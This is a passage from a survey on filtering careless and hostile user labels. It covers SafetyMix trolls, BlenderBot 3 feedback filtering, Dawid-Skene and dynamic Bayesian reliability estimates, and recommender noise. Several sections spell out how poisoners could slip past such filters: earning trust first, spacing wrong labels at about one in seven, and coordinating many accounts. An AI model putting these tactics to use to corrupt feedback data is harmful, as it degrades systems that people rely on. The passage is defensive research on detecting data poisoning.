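The filters also discard a lot of sound data. Against standard trolls, the combined method had a recall of 83% but a precision of 54%. Against lazy trolls, the figures were 86% and 46%. That is acceptable in SafetyMix, where only the final error rate matters, but such flags would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

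None of these filters is designed to distinguish lazy users from hostile ones. If either kind of user exceeds the threshold, the filter removes their records in the same way. The number of disagreements could sometimes separate them. If the classifier were always right, a user who disagreed with it on nine of ten labels would be about 170 times as likely to come from the standard trolls as from the lazy ones. Six disagreements in ten would fit both about equally well. But the count helps only because the simulation gives the two groups different error rates. A hostile user who flipped 40% of their labels would have the same error rate as a lazy troll.

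### Why gaslight trolls get through

With gaslight trolls, every removal filter made the classifier worse than no filter. This happened because, in cross-validation, the classifier that checks one troll's labels is trained on the labels of other trolls, who marked the same kind of message "safe". Helpers send only ordinary messages, so the data contain no difficult unsafe messages with correct labels. The classifier therefore learns to reproduce the trolls' labels, and their histories appear free of errors.

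The helpers' correct "unsafe" labels also start to look suspicious. Per-example removal had a recall of 12% and a precision of 29%, so in a run with about 100 troll records, it removed roughly 12 of them and 29 sound records. If 10% of the helpers' messages are unsafe, as in the full pool, a run has only about ten correct "unsafe" labels, and losing even a few would hurt training.

The result for per-user removal is harder to explain. The method flagged gaslight records with 100% precision and 63% recall, yet its final error rate of 38% was the worst in the table. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. The cause may be the 24 validation messages, which seem to include the trolls' labels as well. Tuning the filter on them could favour a classifier that labels messages as the trolls do.

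Gaslight trolls may also do more damage than the 21% error rate without a filter indicates. The 1,000 test messages are all ordinary, so the test does not measure mistakes on the difficult messages these trolls target.

### Honest errors and adversaries in one pool

SafetyMix's helpers never make mistakes, and no run contains both lazy and hostile users. A year earlier, Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, had put honest errors and adversarial labels into the same dataset. In their *labeler-dependent* noise model, the chance of each error depends on both the item and the person who labeled it. They simulated the labelers with neural networks that made mistakes because they were trained on limited data. An honest labeler reports the label it ranks first, while an adversary reports the one it ranks second, which is usually wrong but plausible.

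One dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each of ten labelers learned from 200 images, and the honest ones got about 7.6% of their labels wrong. The other was SVHN, a collection of house number photographs. It had five labelers, and the honest ones got about 9% of their labels wrong.

Adversaries choose plausible labels, so they often make the same mistakes as honest labelers. In one published example, two of seven honest labelers and two of three adversaries labeled a handwritten 9 as a 7. An adversary whose first choice is wrong may also report the right answer by accident, which happened 1,168 times in one run.

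Only one person labels each image, so there are no second opinions to compare. Dawson and Polikar got around this in three steps:

1. For each labeler, train a model that imitates them, and use it to predict how they would have labelled everyone else's images.
2. For each image, combine the real label with the predicted ones, using an algorithm that estimates how far to trust each labeler.
3. Train the final classifier on the combined labels with a method designed for ordinary label noise.

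One of the two attacks tested was *data flooding*, in which nine honest labelers supplied 1,000 MNIST labels each and a single adversary supplied up to 49,000, or 84% of the total. Three leading methods of the time, which ignored who had supplied each label, failed as the adversary added more labels. The three-step method stayed accurate because the adversary was still only one labeler out of ten in the second step.

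In the other attack, ten labelers supplied 5,800 labels each, and up to nine of them were hostile. The three-step method withstood more hostile labelers than the competing methods did, but it failed when most labelers were hostile. On a site where anyone can open accounts, an attacker would have reason to spread false labels across many accounts. The defence therefore depends on how well the site controls account creation.

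These adversaries should also be easy to spot from their histories, because more than 90% of their labels are wrong. Dawson and Polikar did not test an adversary like the spammer who votes honestly on all mail except one sender's.

### Real conversations with BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tested whether user history helps filters find poor messages in real conversations. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in BlenderBot 3's deployment data to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the filters had to find the poor ones. An existing safety classifier scored each message. Combining a message's score with the average score of the same user's other messages gave better precision and recall than using the message's score alone, for various values of *α*.

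The likely reason is in Meta's main report on the chatbot, *BlenderBot 3*. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more.

So bad behaviour does cluster by user outside the simulation. The check shows less about false labels, because its users had not labelled anything. "Poor" messages also included nonsense and off-topic remarks, so the category again mixes carelessness with hostility.

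Meta later applied the method to real votes. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) collected 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on BlenderBot 3's replies and used them to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would call a reply good. The model was right 80.7% of the time, and per-user removal raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker labels instead of user votes helped much more, raising accuracy to 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes to those labels brought it to 89.2%.

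People who abuse a chatbot can evidently still give it honest feedback, so ignoring all their votes would discard some honest ones. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of participants as adversarial, using a safety classifier that flagged messages in their conversations. When these users marked a reply as off topic, crowdworkers still rated it good 36% of the time, against 39% for the same complaint in standard conversations, so their complaints were about as accurate as anyone else's. Their likes were less informative. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies these users liked, but also of 77% of the replies in the same conversations that got no vote.

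Neither Meta study tested drift. The votes came from about three and a half months in 2022, and the filter treated them as a single batch, with no allowance for changes in a user's reliability over time. Ju and colleagues state that they did not study repeated learning cycles, in which errors might build up or correct themselves. A gradual change in honest behaviour could well cause the filter to remove honest users. If a few users begin to use an old insult as a friendly greeting and mark it "safe", they will disagree with a classifier trained mostly on other people's labels, and per-user removal could then discard everything they submit. If everyone changed at once, the classifier would learn the new meaning from the same batch.

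### Later estimates of user reliability

Removing a hostile user's records can waste information. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023), a direct reply to SafetyMix, simulates 50 users and assigns each of 200 messages to five of them. A statistical model sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user applies each label to each group, which is effectively a confusion matrix. A troll who flips 95% of their labels is nearly as informative as a helper, because the model can reverse the labels. The method inferred the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were such trolls. When 90% were lazy trolls, it did badly, sometimes worse than a simple majority vote. Carelessness therefore did more damage than hostility in this simulation, whereas hostility did more damage in SafetyMix.

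The votes don't determine which group of messages is safe, because swapping the groups reclassifies every helper as a troll and fits the data equally well. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe, which is reasonable for a decent chatbot but could be wrong in a small batch. The study did not compare the method directly with Meta's filters.

The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) draws the same line between spammers, whose answers do not depend on the true label, and adversaries, who answer wrongly on purpose. It singles out adversaries who collude as especially hard to handle. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, place both kinds of user on one scale. Each worker *s* has a competence *β* between −1 and 1, and each item has a quality *r*. The chance that the worker prefers item *a* to item *b* is

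*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*ₛ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

If item *a* is 2 points better than the other item, an ideal worker (*β* = 1) picks it 88% of the time, a random one (*β* = 0) 50% and an adversarial one (*β* = −1) 12%. The algorithm estimates the workers' competence and the items' quality together, without a trusted set, and performed well in tests with both random and adversarial workers. But a negative *β* only means that someone's choices run against the estimated ranking, so an honest person with the opposite taste would also get one.

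Honest users disagree about chatbots much as they do about gray mail. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) studied Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. They asked four committed students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit, and the students agreed very little. The paper suggests finding careless voters by comparing each user's overall ranking of the chatbots with other users' rankings, since people tend to agree more about whole systems than about single answers.

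Reliability estimates also need enough votes per user. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated a confusion matrix for each of 227 annotators and used their preferences to train language models. These models mostly did better on standard benchmarks. But the annotators with the lowest reliability scores were mainly people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A filter based on those scores would penalise newcomers, much as Wikipedia's classifiers did. The study did not test hostile annotators.

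Excluding users can also change which answer counts as correct. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An operator who then checked the filter against the majority of the remaining users would be using a standard that the filter had helped to set.

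## Galaxy Zoo volunteers and reliability estimates that change over time

Meta's filters gave each user a single score for the whole collection period, so someone who labelled carefully for a month and then stopped paying attention got a score that averaged the two periods. Other methods update their estimate of each user's reliability as new labels arrive. These methods were designed for honest observers, such as doctors and volunteer astronomers. An operator who wants to use them against poisoning needs to know how the estimates respond when a user deliberately changes how reliably they label.

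### Estimating labels and reliability together

The standard starting point is a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, with medical diagnosis in mind. Several people label the same items, some of them are better at it than others, and nobody knows the true labels. With the true labels, one could count each person's errors and fill in their confusion matrix. With the confusion matrices, one could work out how probable each label is. Dawid and Skene had neither, so their method alternates between the two:

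1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and use it to estimate everyone's confusion matrix.
2. Use the matrices to compute the probability of each possible label for every item.
3. Use those probabilities to estimate the matrices again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose half of all mail is spam. A careful user reports "spam" for 90% of spam and 10% of wanted mail, and two careless users report it for 60% of spam and 40% of wanted mail. On one message, the careful user votes "not spam" and the careless ones vote "spam". Step 2 multiplies the probabilities:

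| | If the message is spam | If it is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all mail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful user votes "not spam" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First careless user votes "spam" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second careless user votes "spam" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.072 |

The chance that the message is spam is 0.018 / 0.090, or 20%, even though two of the three voters called it spam. In step 3, each careless user's vote counts as 0.8 of an error on wanted mail and 0.2 of a correct label on spam.

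Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if people's errors are independent given the true label. This is a reasonable approximation for strangers but not for accounts that one person controls. Ten such accounts, each with an estimated accuracy of 70%, produce odds of about 4,800 to 1 for any label they all choose, although one person's decision would justify odds of only 2.3 to 1. The accounts also confirm one another in step 3, which raises their estimated accuracy, much as the gaslight trolls in SafetyMix made each other's labels look right.

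### A prior for each volunteer

Counting errors doesn't work well for newcomers. Someone whose first label is wrong has an error rate of 100%, which says almost nothing about them. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, deal with this by giving every confusion matrix a prior, an approach they took from a 2003 model and simplified. The prior consists of *pseudo-counts*, imaginary labels that the user is assumed to have given already. New labels simply add to them:

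*α*ⱼₗ = *α*⁰ⱼₗ + *N*ⱼₗ

Here *α*⁰ⱼₗ is the pseudo-count for giving label *l* to an item whose true label is *j*, and *N*ⱼₗ is the number of times the user has really done so. If the true label is uncertain, the item adds its probability of being *j* instead of a whole count. The estimated chance that the user reports *l* when the truth is *j* is *α*ⱼₗ divided by the total for row *j*. (In statistical terms, each row has a Dirichlet prior, and the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution.)

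Suppose a mail service starts every new user with pseudo-counts of 8 correct and 2 wrong labels on spam. If the user then mislabels two spam messages, the estimate falls from 80% to 67% (8/12) rather than to zero. After a few hundred real labels, the ten imaginary ones barely affect the estimate. This would make reliability scores like those of Huang and colleagues fairer to users who have labelled few messages.

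A prior of this kind models only how often a user is right, not the user's intent, so a posterior estimate of 30% accuracy is compatible with confusion, boredom or sabotage.

Simpson and colleagues tested the method on Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project in which volunteers judged whether telescope images each showed a supernova, an exploding star. The volunteers answered a series of linked questions, and the project turned their answers into a score of −1 (very unlikely), 1 (possible) or 3 (very likely). The true labels came later, from an analysis of each object's light. The test used 963 candidate objects and 26,558 classifications by 1,705 volunteers, about 16 per person.

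The Bayesian method ranked the objects far better than the average score, which the project was using at the time. Two simpler methods also weighted volunteers by their record, but a weighted sum was only slightly better than the average, and weighted majority voting was slightly worse than plain majority voting. The Bayesian method was also fast enough to rerun whenever new data came in. It took 13 seconds on average, compared with 349 seconds for a version based on random sampling.

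The test conditions favored the method, though. The researchers hid the true labels of a fifth of the objects at a time, so the method could compare the volunteers' answers with trusted labels for the other four-fifths. A mail provider has no trusted labels for most of its data. The researchers also chose objects that many experienced volunteers had classified.

Simpson and colleagues grouped the volunteers by confusion matrix and found five types, each with several hundred members. Two types used the scores more or less as intended, and a third avoided the top score even for real supernovae. A fourth almost always answered "not supernova", and a fifth almost never did. On a spam service, a user who answers "not spam" to everything would look like a hired voter, and SafetyMix has a troll that behaves this way. The Galaxy Zoo volunteers in the last two types were presumably just cautious or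 hopeful amateurs. The study did not include anyone known to be hostile.

### Letting the matrix move

The model described so far gives a label from two years ago the same weight as one from this morning. Simpson and colleagues' dynamic version allows a volunteer's confusion matrix to change with every classification. The full equations cover whole matrices, but a single row with two possible answers, right and wrong, is enough to show how they work.

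Let *a* and *b* be the pseudo-counts of right and wrong answers. The model tracks the log-odds of a right answer, *x* = ln(*a*/*b*), whose variance *r* is roughly 1/*a* + 1/*b*. From one label to the next, *x* takes a random step with mean zero and variance *q*:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Since the step is as likely to go up as down, the estimate of *x* stays where it was before the new label arrives, but its variance grows from *r* to *r* + *q*. Turning this back into pseudo-counts gives

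*a* = (1 + exp(*x*)) / (*r* + *q*) and *b* = (1 + exp(−*x*)) / (*r* + *q*)

and the new label then adds 1 to *a* if it is right or to *b* if it is wrong. The result becomes the prior for the next label.

Allowing for a random step shrinks both pseudo-counts by the same factor, *r*/(*r* + *q*), which amounts to discarding a fixed share of the old evidence. With 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, *r* is about 0.21. If *q* is also 0.21, the counts drop to 47.5 and 2.5. The estimated accuracy is still 95%, but it rests on half as much evidence, so the next few labels will move it about twice as far.

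The forgetting rate is therefore *q*, which the model sets from the data. If *p* is the estimated chance of a right answer, then *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable the user's answers are. When a label raises this quantity, *q* equals the increase, and otherwise *q* is zero. A correct label from a reliable user makes the user more predictable, so the model forgets nothing. A wrong label from the 95% user triggers a discount of about 4.5% at the next step. If errors continue until the estimate falls below one half, further errors make the user more predictable, and the forgetting stops.

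After going through the labels in order, the method makes a second pass backwards and corrects each earlier reliability estimate using the labels that came later. This could help an operator who trains a filter once a month. If an account is taken over on the tenth, the first few bad votes may go unnoticed that day, but by the end of the month the later votes will have lowered the account's estimated reliability for the tenth as well. The owner's last honest votes before the takeover would also lose some weight.

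Simpson and colleagues describe four volunteers, each with more than 20,000 classifications. One changed a little early on and then mostly settled. Another drifted steadily away from the top score, both for real supernovae and for other objects. The other two abruptly changed how they scored objects that were not supernovae. One later returned to roughly the old pattern, while the other kept the new one. The researchers attribute the long trends to real changes in behaviour or in the information that volunteers saw, and warn that the earliest movement is partly the estimate moving away from the prior.

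A temporarily hijacked account would also change abruptly and then return to normal, and a sold account would change permanently. The model's estimates show such shifts but not their causes, and nobody established why these volunteers changed.

Only three of the five types of volunteer were present at the start, and the type closest to the designers' idea of a good classifier appeared last, after all 26,558 classifications. Simpson and colleagues suggest that people had learned, or that the project had changed its interface or instructions during development. In the second case, the operator's changes would have shifted many people's matrices.

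The accuracy results above come from the static version. The paper uses the dynamic version to describe how volunteers changed, but doesn't report whether tracking those changes improved the labels.

### How fast accuracy can change

Two years earlier, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, had tracked changing accuracy with a *particle filter*, a method that represents uncertainty as a large collection of guesses, or particles. For one labeller, it works roughly like this:

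1. Keep many guesses at the labeller's current accuracy, say 60%, 75%, 90% and so on.
2. Before each new label, move every guess by a small random amount, since the accuracy may have changed.
3. When the label arrives, weight each guess by how well it predicted the result. A wrong label has a 40% chance under the 60% guess and a 10% chance under the 90% guess, so the lower guess gains four times as much weight.
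4. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and use it to decide whom to ask next.

Donmez and colleagues report that this produced better labels than taking a majority vote of all labellers, with only moderate labelling effort. The estimates also followed the labellers' true accuracy quite well without any checked labels.

*Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) reports that these results come entirely from simulation and describes the method's assumptions. A worker's hidden quality follows *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ, where the *ε*ₜ are random steps, and the researchers fixed the parameters of this process in advance instead of learning them from data. The fixed parameters limit how fast a worker's quality can plausibly change. If a typical step is one percentage point, random steps add up to only about 4.5 points over 20 labels (one point times the square root of 20).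 These settings suit a worker who is getting tired, but they give practically no probability to a jump from 95% accuracy to almost zero, as when a spammer takes over an account, so the estimate will lag behind such a jump.

The model also treats every worker as a "weak learner", which normally means someone who does better than guessing. A hostile user who is wrong nearly every time does worse than guessing, so the filter could at best rate them as useless. A confusion matrix would show that their labels are informative when reversed.

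Jung and colleagues found that real workers didn't fit the simple random walk. They studied 63 people judging whether web pages were relevant to a search, with 163 labels each on average, and fitted a more general model to each worker:

*x*ₜ = *c* + *φxₜ*₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

The chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*ₜ)). The parameter *φ* describes how strongly one label's quality carries over to the next, and *c* pushes quality up or down. Two workers who each make five errors in ten labels can have very different values of *φ*. It is negative for a worker who alternates between right and wrong labels, and positive for one who starts badly and ends well. The the second worker's next label is much more likely to be correct than the overall score of 50% suggests. The model improved predictions of the workers' next labels, but only because the researchers knew which earlier labels were right.

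When *φ* is between −1 and 1, *x* tends to return to a long-run level of *c*/(1 − *φ*). With *c* = 0.1 and *φ* = 0.9, that level is 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73%. This is sensible for honest people who have bad days, but would be less so for a hijacked account, because the model would predict a return to the owner's old accuracy while the spammer is still voting.

Neither study involved hostile users, so none of the changes in accuracy, simulated in one study and real in the other, came from deliberate poisoning.

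### A hijacked account and a missed rule change

Suppose a user has given 100 labels, 95 of them correct, with the errors evenly spread. The user then gives 20 wrong labels in a row. The simplest estimate of accuracy with forgetting keeps two running totals, *C* for correct labels and *T* for all labels, and multiplies both by a factor *λ* before adding each new label:

*C* ← *λC* + 1 if the label is correct, or *λC* if it is wrong

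*T* ← *λT* + 1

The estimate is *C*/*T*. With no forgetting (*λ* = 1), the 20 wrong labels bring it to 95/120, or 79%. With *λ* = 0.9, old labels lose weight so fast that *T* never exceeds 10. Before the wrong labels begin, *C* is about 9.5. After all 20, it is 9.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, so the estimate falls to 12%.

The table adds a slower factor and the self-adjusting rule of Simpson and colleagues. Their rule starts from pseudo-counts of 95 and 5. Here it runs on a single row, with known true labels and no backward pass. The last column shows how many consecutive correct labels would then bring the estimate back to 90%.

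| Forgetting | After 5 wrong labels | After 10 | After 20 | Correct labels to get back to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 86% | 79% | 130 |
| *λ* = 0.99 | 88% | 81% | 70% | 87 |
| Self-adjusting | 90% | 84% | 68% | 82 |
| *λ* = 0.9 | 56% | 33% | 12% | 21 |

The 20 wrong labels might have come about in at least two ways. In one, a spammer guesses the user's password and votes "not spam" on 20 spam messages. In another, the service announces that newsletters now count as spam if the recipient has tried to unsubscribe. The user never reads the announcement and marks 20 such newsletters "not spam", as they always have.

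Every row of the table applies to both users, because the updates depend only on whether each label is right or wrong, and both users got 95 of their first 100 labels right and the next 20 wrong. A full confusion matrix would not separate them either, since both answer "not spam" for messages whose current label is "spam". No value of *λ* can separate them, because any forgetting rate that lowers the spammer's estimate lowers the honest user's by the same amount.

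To tell them apart, the operator needs information that the estimate leaves out. If the rule caused the drift, many users should start making the same mistake on the day it took effect. That isn't conclusive, because the bots that Ramachandran and colleagues described also voted from many accounts at once. The operator could also look for a login from a new country or tell the user about the new rule. An honest user who reads the message will probably start labelling correctly. The spammer might do so too, but would have to give up the attack.

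A user's accuracy can fall even when neither the user nor the rules have changed. In *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2025) give the example of a labelling program that tells birds from mammals by looking for wings, which becomes less accurate if bats become more common. Similarly, a person who trusts every message with a bank's logo will usually be right until someone starts a phishing campaign that uses it.

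### Choosing a forgetting rate

Slow forgetting gives steadier estimates because it averages over more labels. With *λ* = 0.99, the estimate for a user whose true accuracy is a constant 95% is typically off by about 1.5 points by chance. With *λ* = 0.9, it is off by about 5 points, and two mistakes in a row lower it from 95% to 77%. A site that used this setting and suspended anyone whose estimate fell below 80% would often suspend good users.

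Slow forgetting also lets an attacker submit more wrong labels before the site stops using them. Suppose someone opens an account, gives 1,000 correct labels and then attacks, and the site uses a user's labels as long as their estimated accuracy is at least 80%. With no forgetting, the attacker can give 250 wrong labels in a row without falling below 80%. With *λ* = 0.99 the number is 22, and with *λ* = 0.9 it is 2.

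But with *λ* = 0.9, an attacker can give one wrong label in every seven indefinitely without the estimate falling below 80%. A spammer loses little by labelling the rest correctly, since other people's spam is easy to recognise and voting against it may even help by removing competitors. If the wrong labels all concern one sender, one in seven could be enough. The forgetting rate only determines whether the attacker does better by giving wrong labels all at once or spreading them out.

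Mazzetto and colleagues' method avoids guessing the rate of drift. It adapts to the drift it finds, balancing the random error from using too few recent labels against the error from using outdated ones. It has formal guarantees on the quality of its estimates and needs no true labels. However, it assumes that the sources of labels are independent, which colluding accounts are not. The setting includes crowdsourcing, but the drift comes from changes in the data, not from an opponent who chooses when to change behavior.

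Checked labels help more against someone who earns trust first, and the timing of the checks matters. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) compared two ways of using a small number of expert labels per worker. One used them all at the start, and the other saved some for periodic checks. In data from 49 workers judging web pages, predictions of later accuracy tended to be better with periodic checks when each worker had fewer than 25 expert labels. Between checks, one version of the method gave successive unchecked labels weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then restored full weight at the next expert label.

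The workers were ordinary crowdworkers, not attackers, and their accuracy changed over time. The result is still relevant to attacks because a patient attacker would prepare for an entry test. Periodic checks would catch a change in behaviour if the attacker cannot recognise them and if they sometimes include the kind of item under attack. Jung and Lease also point out that agreement with other workers, the usual substitute for expert labels, does not protect against collusion.

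### Real lapses and randomised annotators

Two studies from November 2026 come closest to testing these methods on modern data. One includes real changes in accuracy but no hostile users, and the other simulates bad annotators whose behavior never changes.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". The task is easy, and the workers' accuracy averaged 94.9%. Because the dataset records the order of each worker's answers, Mou and colleagues could compare the first 100 with the second 100. They found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks, ten extra questions meant to catch inattentive workers.

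The 18 workers whose accuracy dropped are about 0.7% of the 2,571, and a few of the drops may be due to chance. If all 2,571 had a steady accuracy of 95%, perhaps one or two would show a drop that large by chance, and weaker workers would show one more often. Harder images do not explain the declines, because other people stayed accurate on the same images. The study counts only people who got worse between the two halves of one short session, so it misses slower changes and lapses that averaged out.

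Three of the workers show how different honest drift can be:

| Worker | Attention checks passed | Accuracy over the session |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 6 of 10 | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a sharp decline |
| 1004 | 9 of 10 | A drop to about 15% around images 100 to 120, then full recovery |
| 54 | 8 of 10 | Improves, stays near perfect, declines late and partly recovers |

Worker 1004's record closely resembles that of the hijacked account in the worked example. At the low point, about 17 of the last 20 labels were wrong, after roughly 100 that were mostly right. An estimate with *λ* = 0.9 would have fallen to a level that suggests sabotage, then recovered within a few dozen images. The researchers call it a temporary lapse, and there is little reason to suspect anything else, since the task was to label pictures of animals and vehicles for a research dataset. On a service that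 spammers attack every day, an operator might well close an account with the same record.

Experts' reliability also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues used the three workers' accuracy curves to train a system that decides, for each image, whether to rely on a classifier or ask a simulated person. Compared with a version that ignored time, a version that used the position in the session and the person's recent results raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with worker 454, from 91.5% to 93.7% with worker 1004, and from 93.9% to 94.8% with worker 54. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, though the gain for worker 54 was too uncertain to confirm.

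Most of the improvement came from knowing the shape of the curve in advance. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the researchers added a temporary drop in accuracy that was absent from the system's training, but it still contributed no more than about 0.6 points in the case they highlight. This is discouraging for catching attackers this way, because an attacker's change of behaviour has no familiar shape and the system would have to rely on recent results alone.

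The study also identifies a problem with any method that stops consulting people it rates poorly. The method gets evidence about a person's accuracy only by asking them, so if it rarely asks, it cannot detect that they have improved again. The particle filter of Donmez and colleagues picks whom to query by estimated accuracy, so it could have the same problem. On a site with user feedback, an honest person who missed a rule change could lose their influence and never regain it, however well they label afterwards. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally asking poorly rated people anyway to gather feedback, which would serve the same purpose as periodic checks.

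The other study, by Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, adds the difficulty of the item. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where a wrong answer to a hard question says less about a student than a wrong answer to an easy one. In a common version, the chance that person *j* labels item *i* correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)))

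where *θ* is the person's ability, *β* the item's difficulty, and *d* how sharply the item separates able people from less able ones. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty gets it right half the time. The true labels are unknown, so the method alternates between labels and abilities much as Dawid and Skene's does. For user feedback, the attraction is that a run of mistakes on hard messages would lower a person's score less than the same run on easy ones.

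Wullschleger and colleagues compared such item response models with Dawid and Skene's method, majority voting and others on six datasets. The item response models were the most consistent and came first on four of the six, by small margins. A further experiment used Dopanim, a set of about 10,000 photographs of easily confused animals, with about five labels per photograph from a pool of 20 people. The researchers replaced all the labels of up to half of these people with random ones. Every method coped with a few random annotators, and the advantage over majority voting grew as their number rose. Dawid and Skene's method did better than the item response models when there were few random annotators, and worse when there were many.

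The annotators the paper calls adversarial behave like an extreme form of SafetyMix's lazy trolls. Dopanim has 15 categories, so two people who label at random agree on the same wrong category only about 6% of the time and rarely outvote anyone, whereas coordinated attackers would agree every time. The random annotators also label at random throughout, so none of them earns trust before mislabeling, and the honest annotators don't change over time either.

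Like Ilagan's model, the item response models can fit the data equally well with good and bad annotators swapped. Wullschleger and colleagues start from the majority vote to avoid this, and expect this approach to fail only if more than half of the labels are wrong. That is unlikely across a whole dataset, but for a single sender whose mail few honest users rate, an attacker with a modest number of accounts could supply enough wrong labels to form a majority. The method would then give low ability scores to the honest users who disagree. This can also happen without an attacker, and Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability scores may be unfair to annotators who hold valid minority views.

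## Film ratings, Community Notes and coordinated rating

A film has no correct rating in the way that a photograph of a truck has a correct label. Someone who gives one star to a film that most people love may have clicked on the wrong star, hated the film, or been trying to lower its average rating on behalf of a rival studio. *Recommender systems*, which use people's past ratings to predict what each user will like, have to learn from data that mix all three kinds of rating.

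### Natural and malicious noise

In 2006 O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre gave the two kinds of bad rating separate names. *Natural noise* comes from careless or inconsistent users, and *malicious noise* from people who try to bias the recommendations. Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues (2021), in *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*, describe their detection method:

1. An administrator selects a trusted set of user data.
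2. A recommender learns from this set and predicts a rating *p* for each rating *r* under suspicion.
3. The method divides the gap between them by the length of the rating scale: *c* = |*r* − *p*| / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ).
4. If *c* is above a chosen threshold, the rating counts as noise.

On a scale of one to five, if a user gives a film one star where the recommender predicts 4.5, the score is the 3.5-star gap divided by the scale's four-star range, or 0.875. Using this score to remove natural noise made the recommender's predictions more accurate. But the score is the same whether the user made a mistake, has unusual taste or is trying to lower the film's rating.

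Better accuracy is also weak evidence that the removed ratings were wrong. Al Jurdi and colleagues describe experiments in which a recommender was trained only on ratings from people who rated films of the same genre consistently. Its predictions improved by 10% to 40%, but people with less consistent ratings generally got worse recommendations. Some of those people presumably rated honestly and liked some comedies but hated others.

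Honest users contradict themselves, though. When users of the film site MoviePilot rated items a second time, their two ratings typically differed by 0.61 points, about a third of the site's typical prediction error of 1.8. In a study by Amatriain and colleagues, 118 people rated a selection of Netflix films in three separate trials. They were most consistent at the ends of the scale and least consistent in the middle. Attackers usually give their target the highest or lowest rating, so a false extreme rating is less likely to be an honest mistake than a false middling one. But people who sincerely love or hate a film also give extreme ratings.

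Later methods did not need the trusted set. Toledo and colleagues compare each rating with those the user usually gives and the film usually receives. If both are mostly four or five stars, the method flags a lower rating as possible noise. If that rating also differs enough from a standard recommender's prediction, the method replaces it with the prediction. This would correct a rival's false one-star rating, but it would also overwrite an honest one-star rating from a viewer who usually rates films highly and hated this one.

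*Noisy but non-malicious user detection in social recommender systems* (2013) classifies users rather than individual ratings. Its method counts how often a user gives very different ratings to closely related items, and classes users with many such contradictions as noisy but not malicious. The inference about malice is shaky because an attacker's ratings can be contradictory, if they promote one film and rate its sequel poorly, or consistent, if they give one star to everything from the same studio.

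Current surveys separate honest errors from deliberate attacks by cause and remedy. In *Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) classify accidental clicks and gifts bought for other people as natural noise, which can be handled by correcting individual records or reducing their effect. Malicious attacks typically come from fake accounts, and one of the main remedies is to find those accounts and remove them or give them less weight. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether someone designed the bad data on purpose.

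Some users create false records on purpose but may only want privacy, so neither honest error nor data poisoning describes them well. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues, 2025) discusses people who manipulate their own profiles to confuse the recommender. One rule classes a user as "opted out" if noise makes up more than half of their activity on the last day.

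### Labels that benefit the user

People can also choose a label for their own benefit without caring what a model learns from it. In *A Pitfall of Learning from User-generated Data*, Nemoto and Jain (2020) studied DonorsChoose, a website where teachers at US public schools ask for donations. Each project has a grade level, a subject and a poverty level, and they treat all three as the users' own choices. They call grade and subject *objective classes*, but call poverty a *subjective class* because claiming more poverty could attract more donations.

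Nemoto and Jain compared the poverty labels with census data. Only 3.24% of projects labelled "highest poverty" belonged in that category, and more than 90% belonged in "low" or "moderate". But 95% of the "low poverty" labels were correct. If users exaggerated to win donations, one would expect errors in a single direction like this.

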